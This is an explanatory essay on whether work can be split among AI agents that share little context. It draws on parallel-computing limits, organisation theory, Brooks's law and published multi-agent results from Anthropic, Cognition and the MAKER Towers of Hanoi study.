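# Which tasks can be split among AI agents that share little context, and how much paid work is like this

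## What it means for a task to split into parts

Using many AI agents on one job helps a lot only if the job splits into subtasks that need little shared context. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (Epoch AI, August 2025), Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain called the fraction of tasks with this structure an open problem, but said they believed most economically relevant tasks have it.

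Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, uses "agent" as most people do, to mean a language model that runs in a loop. The agent reads its instructions, picks an action such as searching the web, editing a file or running a test, reads the result, and picks again until the job is finished. Its context is everything it has in view when it acts (instructions, open files, earlier steps and their results). The context window is the most text the model can take in at once, and accuracy tends to fall as the text in view grows, an effect called context degradation. Two agents that run on the same model have had the same training, so they start with the same knowledge of English, accountancy and programming, but neither has the other's context. If one agent finds out that a customer changed its name in March, the other can't use that fact until someone or something passes it on.

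A common arrangement has a lead agent and several workers. The lead divides the job, writes instructions for each subtask, and combines the results. Each worker starts with its own context, which contains little beyond its instructions. Claude Research, a product of the AI company Anthropic that answers questions by searching many sources, works this way. The lead and workers exchange information through handoffs, usually summaries, which leave out details. These omissions are harmless on some jobs but ruin the result on others. Most of the difficulty in Ho and Denain's question is therefore in working out what "shared context" means, which has to be done before anyone can start counting tasks.

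### Work, depth and Amdahl's law

Computer scientists faced a simpler version of this problem decades ago, when they had to work out how far a computation could be spread over many processors. They usually use a dependency graph, in which each step is a point and an arrow from step A to step B means that B can't begin until A has finished. Westrick (2025), in *The Work-Span Cost Model*, defines two quantities on such a graph. Total work, W, is the number of steps, which is also the time one processor needs if every step takes one unit. Serial depth, S (Westrick's word is "span"), is the number of steps on the longest path. The job takes at least S units of time however many processors there are, because the steps on that path have to happen one after another. The parallel speedup therefore can't exceed W/S.

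One example is a small software project from a programming course, UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*. The team first settles an interface, the set of commands through which other programs will use the software. Then one agent can write the parser while another writes the documentation and a third writes the benchmarks. Integration tests can start only when all three are finished, and the release comes after the tests. Suppose each of the six steps takes an hour. Then W is 6 and S is 4, so no team can be more than 1.5 times as fast as one agent. Two agents need five hours, three need four, and a fourth agent would have nothing to do.

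The shape of the graph limits how fast a task can finish, and scheduling is the easy part. If no processor sits idle while a step is ready, P processors finish within W/P + S. No schedule can beat the larger of W/P and S, so this simple rule never takes more than twice the optimal time. Real teams of agents add some waiting. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), on teams of coding agents, identifies two sources: an agent works through its own subtasks one at a time, and it may have to wait for an upstream subtask assigned to another agent.

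The best-known statement of that limit is older and cruder. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was defending the single fast processor against people who wanted to wire many processors together. About 40 per cent of the instructions in production runs, he observed, went on data housekeeping, which looked sequential. A dedicated machine might halve that share, though it probably couldn't cut it to a third, and so he put the ceiling at five to seven times the sequential rate. His paper contained no equations. Others later condensed the argument into a formula, in which s is the serial share of the job and N the number of processors, or agents:

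speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a job takes one agent one unit of time, the share s that must be done serially still takes time s with N agents, while the time for the remaining 1 − s is divided by N. When s is 10 per cent, 10 agents work about 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 agents work about 9.2 times as fast, and no number of agents reaches 10 times.

Speedups from teams of language models seem to stay under this ceiling. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents sets of twenty programming subtasks with fixed dependencies. In one version eighteen subtasks were independent, in another ten formed a chain, and in a third sixteen were linked by dependencies. When the subtasks were assigned in advance, speedups followed the order the formula predicts, and the mostly serial version had almost no speedup. Even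 on the highly parallel version, teams running two of the three models fell clearly short of the ceiling. This is expected because Amdahl's formula leaves out all coordination overhead (models of research progress often represent such losses with a single exponent, lambda).

The formula also assumes a job of fixed size, which Gustafson (1988) disputed in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*. He reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for simulations with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. The formula would have allowed roughly 110 to 200. He argued that people who get more processors take on a bigger problem, and the serial part hardly grows with it. If the serial part takes 10 per cent of the running time on a 100-processor machine, the machine does 90.1 times as much work as one processor could have done in that time.

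Amdahl and Gustafson were each right about their own case. A client who wants one contract reviewed by lunchtime faces Amdahl's limit, while a firm with a growing pile of contracts is in Gustafson's position. The fraction of tasks that split therefore depends on what counts as one task. Ten thousand customer emails can be counted as one highly parallel job or as ten thousand small serial ones. The serial part can also be human work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same formula, with human thinking about the novel parts of a job in place of s.

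Length and difficulty are poor guides to the shape of the graph. In *MAC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate teams of agents. Single or mainly serial tasks made up 98 per cent of the sample from GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 98 per cent from SWE-bench Verified (real bug reports from software projects) and 74 per cent from Terminal-Bench 2.0 (jobs at a command line). These are test questions, so the figures are not an estimate of how common such tasks are in paid work, but they do mean that a team's score on GAIA provides almost no evidence about splitting tasks.

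### Order and information

The obstacle discussed so far is order dependence, where one step has to wait for another's result. Information dependence is a separate obstacle. It arises when two parts need the same knowledge or must make matching choices, whether or not one has to come first. People often confuse the two, but a task can have either one without the other.

- Sorting 1,000 invoices by type of expense has neither. Nobody needs to see invoice 412 in order to file invoice 413, and with a fixed list of expense types a thousand agents could finish in about the time one invoice takes. (The example is more fragile than it looks. Ask for duplicates to come out as well, and two copies that landed in different agents' piles will slip through.)
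- A long ledger reconciled month by month has order dependence only. June opens with May's closing balance, so June waits, but whoever does June needs that single number from May and nothing else. Twelve agents could each hold a tiny context, and the job would take as long as it takes one agent. A sensible bookkeeper would match every month's entries in parallel and carry the balances forward at the end, which shortens the chain a great deal. Serial depth belongs to a method as much as to a job.
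- Chapters of one novel, written at once, have information dependence only. Given an outline, an agent can start chapter 20 while chapter 3 is still blank. But if the author of chapter 3 gives the sister a limp, and the outline has no limp in it, she will be running for a train in chapter 20. Amdahl's formula, with s near zero, promises thirty agents a speedup of nearly thirty. They would produce a bad book very quickly.
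- Debugging an unfamiliar system has both. The result of each test decides which test to run next, and the meaning of any one result depends on what all the earlier ones ruled out. An agent that joins at the fortieth test with a half-page summary will probably repeat some of the first thirty-nine.

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities. The dependencies it lists include prerequisites, where one activity must finish before another starts, and "shared characteristics", where separate choices must match. For example, several people in one office who want a new rug have to agree on its colour, but none of them has to choose first.

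Chen and colleagues formally define the distinction for AI agents. They describe each subtask by its objective, its inputs, its outputs, and the shared resources it reads or changes. A dependency exists when one subtask needs an output or a condition that another provides. Dependencies have a direction and never form a loop. A coupling exists when two subtasks change a shared resource in ways that affect each other, and it doesn't determine which comes first. In one of their trials, different workers handled the bookings and the calendar for 20 volunteers, and after a round of corrections the booking and calendar dates still didn't match for six volunteers.

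Coupling in this sense is narrower than information dependence because it requires a resource that both agents use. The UT Austin course starts with a similar test, which counts two tasks as independent if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. It then adds an important exception. Agents working in different files can still depend on each other if both must follow a rule that changes as the work goes on.

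An arrow in the graph usually includes some information dependence. Malone and Crowston divide the link between a producer and a consumer into three requirements. The producer must finish first, the product must reach the consumer, and it must be in a form the consumer can use. Waiting meets only the first requirement. In another trial by Chen and colleagues, some workers allocated places in a market and others drew up inspections. Each set of results was internally consistent, but 39 of the 48 inspections disagreed with the allocations they were supposed to follow.

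Some work also loops back. Organisation theorists call this reciprocal interdependence, which *Harder Than the Task* (2026) defines as a case where each activity's output becomes an input for the other and both must adjust as they go. An architect and a structural engineer work like this. A graph without loops can represent their work only as a long series of rounds, with a lot of depth and many handoffs.

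Information dependence, unlike order dependence, can be resolved easily by settling the shared information beforehand. The thirty novelists, for example, could all get a page about the sister. *Organization design* (2012), a paper on what agents in an organisation need to know about one another, makes the general point that even agents who depend on each other need not exchange any information. Standards often replace that exchange, as when two factories make nuts and bolts that fit without communicating. A task can therefore still be split when its parts share information, provided the information is short and everyone can have it at the start. Splitting is harder when the information is too bulky to copy into every worker's context, or when nobody has it until the work is half done.

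Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020), in *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*, distinguish interdependence in what people do from interdependence in what they know. They write that mid-century theorists could treat the two as one because managers understood the work well enough to divide it in advance. In their view, managers can no longer divide much of today's work in advance because new elements keep turning up while people are doing it.

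### Simon's watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) is the classic account of systems whose parts interact weakly. Herbert Simon wanted to explain why complex things so often consist of parts within parts. He told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 pieces each. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, which makes 111 small assemblies per watch.

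Suppose there is one chance in a hundred of an interruption while either man adds a piece. Tempus then completes about 44 watches per million attempts and loses around 100 pieces' worth of work each time the phone rings. Hora completes nine assemblies in ten and loses about five pieces' worth. Simon's estimate is that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (His shortcut charges Hora five pieces per attempt, when most attempts run to the full ten. Correcting for that gives something nearer 2,000, and the moral survives.)

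Another of his examples is closer to a team of agents. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he will need only about 500. Ten burglars could then take a dial each and work without communicating. The click is a verifier, a signal that a piece of work is right, and it checks each part separately. Without it, no burglar can tell whether his dial is set correctly, because only the whole combination can be tested.

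Few real systems divide into independent parts as cleanly as the faulty safe. Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its parts are weak but not negligible. His example was a well-insulated building where the walls between rooms let a little heat through and the thin partitions between cubicles in each room let through a lot. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room evens out within hours, almost regardless of the other rooms, and the whole building evens out after several days. Simon concluded that each part of such a system behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the others only in an aggregate way in the long run. In the building, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how temperatures will change once each room has evened out.

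Applied to agents, the short-run proposition means that workers can work alone for a while. The long-run one explains why a summary might be enough when they return, since the lead needs to know the overall state of each part but not its internal details. Both hold only for a limited time, and only if the task is divided where its parts interact weakly. A team that splits up closely connected work will need constant handoffs. Even with a good split, the agents' work will drift apart if they never compare notes.

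Simon granted that such systems are extremely rare among all conceivable systems, but he found them everywhere in nature and society. One of his examples was the firm, where colleagues in one department deal with each other more than with people elsewhere. This suggests that work can be split, but the divisions between jobs may be a poor guide to how well a single job splits. Raveendran and colleagues describe how managers in classic organisation design grouped the subtasks that depended on each other most into one job, leaving the weaker links to run between jobs. If jobs came about this way, agents that each take over a whole job would benefit from those weak links, while eight agents that divide up one person's job may be splitting it where the parts interact most.

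### Three uses of many agents

Published results about "multi-agent systems" group together three practices that provide different evidence about whether a task can be split. One is independent attempts, in which several agents each try the whole task without communicating, and the system keeps the best or most common answer. Epoch AI gives xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and OpenAI's o3-pro as examples. Each agent has the full task in its context, so good results show that extra attempts help but don't show whether the task can be split.

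In a division of labour, each agent gets a different subtask, as in Claude Research. In a communicating team, the agents also exchange results while they work. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code falls between the two, because its workers get separate subtasks but can change the same files, so their edits can conflict.

How the agents are organised can matter as much as the task. Mieczkowski and colleagues ran their programming subtasks a second time with teams that had to divide the work themselves by sending messages. The median team with preassigned subtasks had been 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, but the median self-organising team was only 0.88 times as fast. The self-organising teams also failed 19 tests, compared with 4 for the preassigned teams. Agents overwrote each other's files and started writing functions before the functions they relied on existed. The dependency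 graphs were the same in both runs, so a bad result from a communicating team may come from poor coordination rather than from how the task divides. A good result is also hard to interpret, because the messages may have supplied the context that the split took away.

Only division of labour with short handoffs directly addresses Ho and Denain's question. If workers see little of each other's context, and the lead combines their parts into something as good as one agent with the full context would have made, then the task has the structure Ho and Denain describe. A worse result is harder to interpret, because the lead may have divided the task in the wrong place.

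## The view that most valuable work can be split

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho and Denain forecast that as AI companies set their models longer and longer tasks, the gains from running several agents in parallel would become too large to ignore. They argue that parallel agents are more accurate and save time and memory, and that some work, above all programming, is valuable enough to pay for the extra computing. Teams of agents gain much only where a task splits into parts with little shared context, but in their view most valuable tasks do split that way, especially if the agents can occasionally share some context.

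The case for the accuracy premise is that nobody can predict every step in solving a difficult problem, so it helps to have several agents try different strategies. Some of the evidence, such as Grok 4 Heavy's strong results, comes from independent attempts and so has no bearing on splitting. Ho and Denain concede that many of the gains come from using more tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes and that its customers pay for. But they argue that context degradation would keep a single agent from using that many tokens well.

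The value of saving time is easier to argue for. Someone with a hundred emails to answer would, if he could, make a hundred copies of himself and answer them all at once. AI developers also benefit, since they can't improve a training method quickly if each test of a change takes several days.

But splitting work among agents can be expensive, and users of a consumer product may well prefer a cheaper, somewhat worse answer. Ho and Denain respond by pointing to programming, which they say made up most language-model use in August 2025 and was worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Claude Code was already handing subtasks to subagents, the usual term among developers for workers that a lead agent starts.

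Even if all of this is right, it only shows that splitting a task is worthwhile when the task can be split. Ho and Denain believe that most valuable tasks can be split, but they didn't sample tasks or count anything, and their most developed example, programming, is only one line of work.

Allowing for occasional sharing makes the belief easier to accept but harder to test, because nearly any task qualifies if the agents share enough. The thirty novelists, for instance, could send each other notes as they wrote. Even debugging an unfamiliar system would qualify, though the notes would have to include almost everything each agent had seen. Which tasks qualify therefore depends on how often the agents can share, and Ho and Denain don't put a number on "occasionally".

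### Five subtasks in one context or in five

The memory premise concerns the KV cache, where a language model stores sets of numbers called keys and values for every token in its context. The cache grows with the context, but it means the model doesn't have to recompute these numbers each time it writes another token. Ho and Denain imagine a job with five independent subtasks. If one agent does them in sequence, its cache still holds the keys and values from the first four when it reaches the fifth.

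Suppose a task has five subtasks of 10,000 tokens each. A single agent that does all five ends with 50,000 tokens in its cache and holds 25,000 on average. If five agents each do one subtask in their own context, each ends with 10,000 tokens and holds 5,000 on average. A standard model compares each new token with everything already in the cache, so the single agent makes about 1.25 billion comparisons and the five agents together make about 250 million.

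This saving comes from separating the contexts and has little to do with running the agents simultaneously. One agent that wiped its context after each subtask would save as many comparisons. Five full caches held at once take up as much memory as the single agent's cache at its largest, but for a fifth of the time. The example also assumes that the subtasks are independent. If the fifth depended on a detail from the second, keeping the earlier tokens in context would no longer be wasteful. The example shows how much a split saves once somebody knows that the task can be split.

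### Anthropic's Research system

The main example supporting this view is Claude Research, which Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes. A lead agent receives the user's question, plans an approach, and saves the plan outside its context, because the system truncates contexts longer than 200,000 tokens. The lead then starts workers, typically three to five at once, and gives each a brief with an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the subtask. Each worker searches, evaluates the results, searches again, and returns condensed findings. The lead reads these and decides whether to start more workers. Once the lead has enough information, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

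The lead's briefs to its workers mattered a lot. Early on, the lead wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early agents also started 50 workers for simple questions. Anthropic's engineers responded by writing rules into the lead's own instructions, so people supplied part of the skill of dividing the work. The rules set one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four agents for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

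On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team with the model Claude Opus 4 as lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The team divided the job among its workers and found the right names, while the single agent searched slowly, in sequence, and failed. This job resembles the pile of invoices, since nobody needs to know who sits on Apple's board to look up Oracle's. Anthropic reported that teams did especially well on broad questions like this, with many independent directions to follow.

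Anthropic's teams also used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents (about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times). On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use by itself explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. That analysis concerns a different test from the one with the 90.2 per cent gain, but it raises the question of how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from using more tokens. Anthropic itself thought that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) summarises the sceptics' argument that one agent using the same number of tokens should do at least as well.

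Ho and Denain repeat Anthropic's figure that parallel work cut research time by up to 90 per cent on complex questions. But Anthropic was comparing the system with its own early agents, which ran searches one after another, and some of the improvement came from letting each worker use three or more tools at once.

All these results date from June 2025 and come from models that Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic warned that teams of agents were at the time a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other. It also wrote that most coding tasks had fewer parts that could truly run in parallel than research did. This is a problem for Ho and Denain's argument, which relies most on coding.

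Anthropic's later advice, in *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* from January 2026, is narrower. It recommends splitting work only where "context can be truly isolated". Teams use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and they often take longer overall because they do more computing. Their main benefit is thoroughness. For example, when a customer-support agent is diagnosing a fault, looking up the customer's orders adds more than 2,000 tokens to its context, of which it needs perhaps 50 to 100. A second agent can read the whole order history and return one line with everything the support agent would have used.

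Ho and Denain's forecast about how teams of agents would be organised has held up well. They expected models to decide for themselves how many agents to start and how to divide a task, instead of following hand-written rules like Anthropic's. OpenAI now offers developers a feature in which a lead agent can create workers, send them further information and combine their results. By default, up to three workers can be active at a time. OpenAI still suggests using a single agent when each step depends directly on the previous one, or when several agents would compete to change the same resource.

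### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more extreme split. Its system, MAKER, gave each step of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle to a separate agent and finished without a mistake. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

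In the 2025 experiments that prompted this work, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution themselves could handle five or six disks, but their accuracy collapsed with more. Even a small error rate ruins a long solution, because an agent that gets 999 out of 1,000 moves right has practically no chance of getting a million right in a row.

In MAKER, each agent sees the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns one move and the new position, which the system passes to the next agent. Under the strategy, the agent moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve that disk. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't move the smallest disk.

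Several agents attempt each move independently, and the system accepts the first answer that is k votes ahead of every other. Let p be the chance that one agent gets the move right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree with each other. When p is above one half, the right answer wins the vote with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

and the chance of finishing s moves without error is this number raised to the power s. Take p as 0.999. For the 20-disk puzzle, a lead of two votes gives a 35 per cent chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9 per cent. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer job needs only slightly more voting at each step.

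Voting is also why the pieces are so small. If each agent made ten moves, two votes would match only when all ten moves matched, and agents would less often get the whole sequence right. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

To reduce errors that agents have in common, MAKER also discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers are more likely to be wrong, and beyond about 700 tokens roughly one in ten was. With these rules and a three-vote lead required to accept an answer, gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, got every move right. The hardest move took 18 rounds of voting.

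It works because the state of the puzzle is small and complete. An agent needs only the positions of the 20 disks and the previous move, which fit in a few dozen numbers. Anchan and Sen describe the general tradeoff. A fresh context avoids the errors that build up in a long one, and splitting helps when this benefit outweighs what the handoff loses. On this puzzle, a correct handoff loses nothing the agent needs. The strategy also fixes one right answer for each move, so the system can count votes by checking which answers are identical.

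None of this makes the job faster. Agents can vote in parallel on one move, but they can't start move 500 until move 499 is done. Like the monthly ledger, the puzzle has order dependence but hardly any information dependence. MAKER is good evidence that a tiny context can be enough for each step of a long job, but it provides no evidence that a large team can finish such a job sooner.

Meyerson and colleagues have larger tasks in mind for MAKER. They mention the iPhone, to which about a billion people contribute through its supply chain. One could also cite firms in general, or the earlier trials of "factored cognition", in which people solved problems in small pieces. But Cognizant, whose laboratory built MAKER, describes the achievement in its announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), as "flawless execution of a known plan", and in most paid work someone has to find the plan.

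A bad plan can lead to a wrong answer even when workers complete every subtask correctly. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) gives an example from a search system with a lead and workers. The system had to identify the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. The lead's first query should have been about his father. A small model in that role instead sent a query about his mother, and the worker correctly identified her as Anne Livingstone. The next query was about Anne's parents, and the system gave the wrong grandmother. Every lookup was accurate, so voting on the lookups wouldn't have helped.

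Meyerson and colleagues did try a version in which agents also split up the problem. Some agents propose ways to break it into two simpler problems, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on each part. With enough votes, this method multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95 per cent accuracy on six-digit numbers. This is a start, but multiplication already has textbook methods for breaking it into smaller steps.

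Having the right plan isn't always enough either. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested one-step agents with the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, in which rows of red and blue checkers have to change places by slides and jumps. They gave the agents the strategy, and the board again contains everything an agent needs. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76 per cent of runs with 11 checkers on each side, but in only 16 per cent with 12, which takes 168 moves. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, usually because it left out a checker while copying a long row of the same colour. When the chance of a correct answer is below one half, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win, and agents that see only the latest board can't recover the correct one.

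Pushkin and Abbé got further by giving the agents slightly more context. Where the first votes disagreed, agents worked out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it, and the system pooled their answers. This solved the puzzle with 13 checkers a side in 76 per cent of runs, but used nearly five times as many tokens. The hard moves also differed a lot between models, so a mixed team might do better still. But the smallest possible context was too small even for a puzzle with a known strategy and a board that can be described in one line.

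Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into such small steps, or would take too much computing to divide. They are hopeful because everything a language model does already breaks down into primitive operations on a chip, so there may be a useful level of division between those operations and the whole problem. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because operations on a chip can draw on a large shared memory that an agent with a short brief lacks.

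## The view that shared context holds most valuable work together

In June 2025, the day before Anthropic described Claude Research, Walden Yan advised developers not to build teams of agents. Yan is a co-founder of Cognition (not Cognizant), which sells the programming agent Devin. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) argued that most real-world tasks are full of small points that a worker can misunderstand, and that agents make conflicting decisions when they can't see what the others have decided.

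### Decisions that nobody wrote down

Yan gives the example of building a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player taps the screen to steer a bird between green pipes. A lead agent asks one worker to make a moving background with pipes and hit boxes, the areas used to detect whether the bird has crashed, and another to make a bird that moves up and down. The first worker misreads its brief and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like it belongs in a game and moves nothing like the original. The lead then has to combine two parts that were both built wrong.

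Yan wanted workers to get the full record of what the lead had seen and done. He thought sending both workers only the user's original request was too weak a fix, because a real request usually comes out of a long conversation, and the lead has often read files and run commands before deciding how to divide the job. Any of those details might change what the request means.

Even with the full record, the two agents may still produce a bird and a background in clashing styles. Both now know that they are making Flappy Bird, but they work at the same time and can't see each other's work. In Yan's words, "actions carry implicit decisions". An agent that writes the code for a bird chooses its size, its colours and how fast it falls, usually without recording that it made these choices. Meanwhile the other agent is choosing how wide to make the gap between the pipes, and the right width depends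 on how fast the bird falls.

A page of agreed measurements would fix this game, but writing one requires knowing in advance which choices will clash. Yan recommended a single agent that works through the job in sequence. For very long jobs, he suggested adding a second model that compresses the history into key details and decisions, though he admitted that this is hard to get right. The compression is also a handoff, so a single agent loses detail too if the job is long enough.

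Cognition had seen errors arise even when one model handed a single edit to another. In 2024 many programming tools, including its agent Devin, had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often got the edit wrong because the description was slightly ambiguous, though its own limitations probably contributed. By 2025 a single model usually did both steps.

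People in this position would talk it out, but Yan thought that agents in 2025 couldn't do so reliably. A more recent study from Emory and Stanford, reported by the news site Infobae in November 2026, also found that agents discuss things badly. Teams of agents did worse than their best member, even when they knew which one was the expert. They tended to average the expert's opinion with everyone else's.

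Yan has since partly changed his mind. In *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), written ten months after the first essay, he reports that Cognition now runs several kinds of agent teams in its products. He still thinks that agents writing in parallel make conflicting choices. In his experience, teams work best when one agent does all the writing and the others advise it.

One of these arrangements goes against Yan's earlier advice to share everything. A second agent reviews the code that Devin writes and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, about 58 per cent of them severe. The reviewer works best when it hasn't seen any of Devin's context. He attributes this partly to context degradation, since Devin may have been working for hours, and partly to the reviewer being freer to question the user's instructions if it never saw them. Devin then uses its fuller context to decide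 which reported bugs to act on.

Cognition has also begun to divide work among agents, with a manager Devin that can split a large job among child Devins and combine their results. At first, managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and wrote them as if the children had the same context they did. The children didn't pass on discoveries that other children needed. Cognition's engineers had to work on each problem separately, and Yan says they are still improving on all of them.

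He gives less weight to public demonstrations in which many agents build something large, because those projects had a simple test of success that most software lacks. But his claim about "most" is no better supported than Ho and Denain's, since he didn't count tasks either. A defender could add that firms can easily outsource work that divides neatly, which tends to make it cheap, so the remaining expensive work may be harder to divide than average. This guess is plausible, and the way jobs bundle tasks has some bearing on it.

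### Brooks's law

Software managers had this problem with people long before there were agents. Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system that had more than 1,000 people working on it at its peak. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, attacked the habit of measuring jobs in man-months, as if people and months were interchangeable. They are for picking cotton, he wrote, because the pickers don't need to communicate. Programmers do, and it costs them time in two ways. Each newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, so the cost of training grows in proportion to the number of workers. And if each part of the job must be coordinated with every other part, the number of channels between n workers is

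n(n − 1)/2

Five workers have 10 channels and 50 workers have 1,225.

Suppose a job takes 1,000 hours of work and every pair of workers has to spend one hour talking. Each of n workers then spends 1,000/n hours working and n − 1 hours talking. The job finishes fastest with about 32 workers, who take roughly 62 hours. A team of 100 takes 109 hours, and each worker spends 99 of them talking.

Brooks introduced his law, that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", as an outrageous oversimplification. In his example, three programmers have four months for a job of 12 man-months, but the first quarter of the work takes them two months. Nine man-months remain, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them while the other two get two man-months of work done, which leaves seven man-months for five people. On these figures alone, the larger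 team would finish about two and a half weeks before the original three. Brooks concludes that the larger team would finish just as late as the original three, because dividing the job again wastes some finished work and makes testing longer, so his law depends on how large those two losses are.

He also cites figures from Joel Aron, a manager at IBM who studied nine large systems. Programmers wrote about 10,000 instructions a year where they and the parts of the system interacted very little, and about 1,500 where they interacted a lot. The systems with many interactions may also have been harder in other ways.

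Agents are much easier to train than people, since any number of copies can read the same briefing at once without taking an experienced worker off the job. Communication is still a burden. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measured teams of up to nine agents and found that communication overhead grew faster than the number of agents. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models finished more tasks in total when the team doubled from 10 agents to 20, but agents struggled to handle requests and submit work in time. Efficiency scores fell from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4 to 46.8 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini.

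A hierarchy needs far fewer channels, though. If everyone except the lead reports to one person, 50 people need only 49. Brooks made this point himself, and wrote that the purpose of organisation is to reduce communication. He favoured Harlan Mills's "surgical team", in which one programmer designs and writes the code and nine others support him. With these ten-person teams, a project of 200 people has to coordinate only the 20 lead programmers, which takes 190 channels instead of 19,900. Yan's preferred team of one writer and several advisers is similar.

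Hierarchies lose detail. Brooks called the tree a barely passable approximation to the network of people who need to talk, which is why organisations add committees and task forces. In a hierarchy with one lead, seven managers and 42 workers, if a worker in one group finds out something that a worker in another group needs, the news must go up through a manager to the lead, then down through another manager to the second worker. If each of these four handoffs passes on nine in ten such facts, about a third never arrive. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats this as a structural limit, because agents have to compress their reasoning into short messages and the loss compounds from layer to layer. A formal argument for using single agents starts from the same loss. A good structure can still help. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports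 a better balance of quality, cost and speed from a structured pattern of links than from existing ways of organising agents.

A shared record avoids the chain of summaries, and 50 workers need only 50 channels to it. Brooks tried this on OS/360, where every programmer had a copy of a workbook containing all the project's documents. Within six months it was about five feet thick. Some 150 pages of changes arrived each day, and filing them took a significant part of the working day. Switching to microfiche saved a million dollars, but Brooks noticed a drawback, since filing the paper pages by hand had made people read them.

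If 50 agents each add 2,000 tokens to a shared record and every agent reads all 100,000, the team reads 5 million tokens. Total reading grows with the square of the number of agents, even though the number of channels grows only in proportion to it. Agents can search the record instead, but an agent will only look for a fact if it suspects that the fact exists.

The computer scientist David Parnas proposed nearly the opposite of the workbook. He thought programmers would do best if they were shielded from the details of everyone else's parts. Brooks objected that this requires complete and precise interfaces, and called relying on them a recipe for disaster. In the 1995 edition of his book, he conceded that Parnas had been right. Programmers can evidently work with much less shared context when someone has designed the boundaries between their parts well.

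### Knowledge that never reaches the briefing

Hierarchies, records and interfaces all require somebody to know what to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that much of what people know can't be written down. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he gives the example of riding a bicycle, which he could do without being able to say how he kept his balance. He argues that people know some things only by relying on them while they attend to something else. In his view, such a detail loses the meaning it had as part of the whole when they turn their full attention to it.

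In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that nearly everyone has some useful knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" that nobody else has. A central planner works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality in ways that may matter a great deal for a particular decision. People also can't first send everything they know to a central board and wait for orders.

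A lead agent can be in the planner's position. Suppose it has read 400 emails from a supplier and asks a worker to draft next year's contract. In one email, the supplier mentioned that the factory closes every August. The lead has no reason to think of this when it writes the brief, so it leaves it out. The worker has no reason to ask, and sets a delivery date of 15 August. The lead could have included the closure in one line, but nobody knew it would matter until the worker chose a date.

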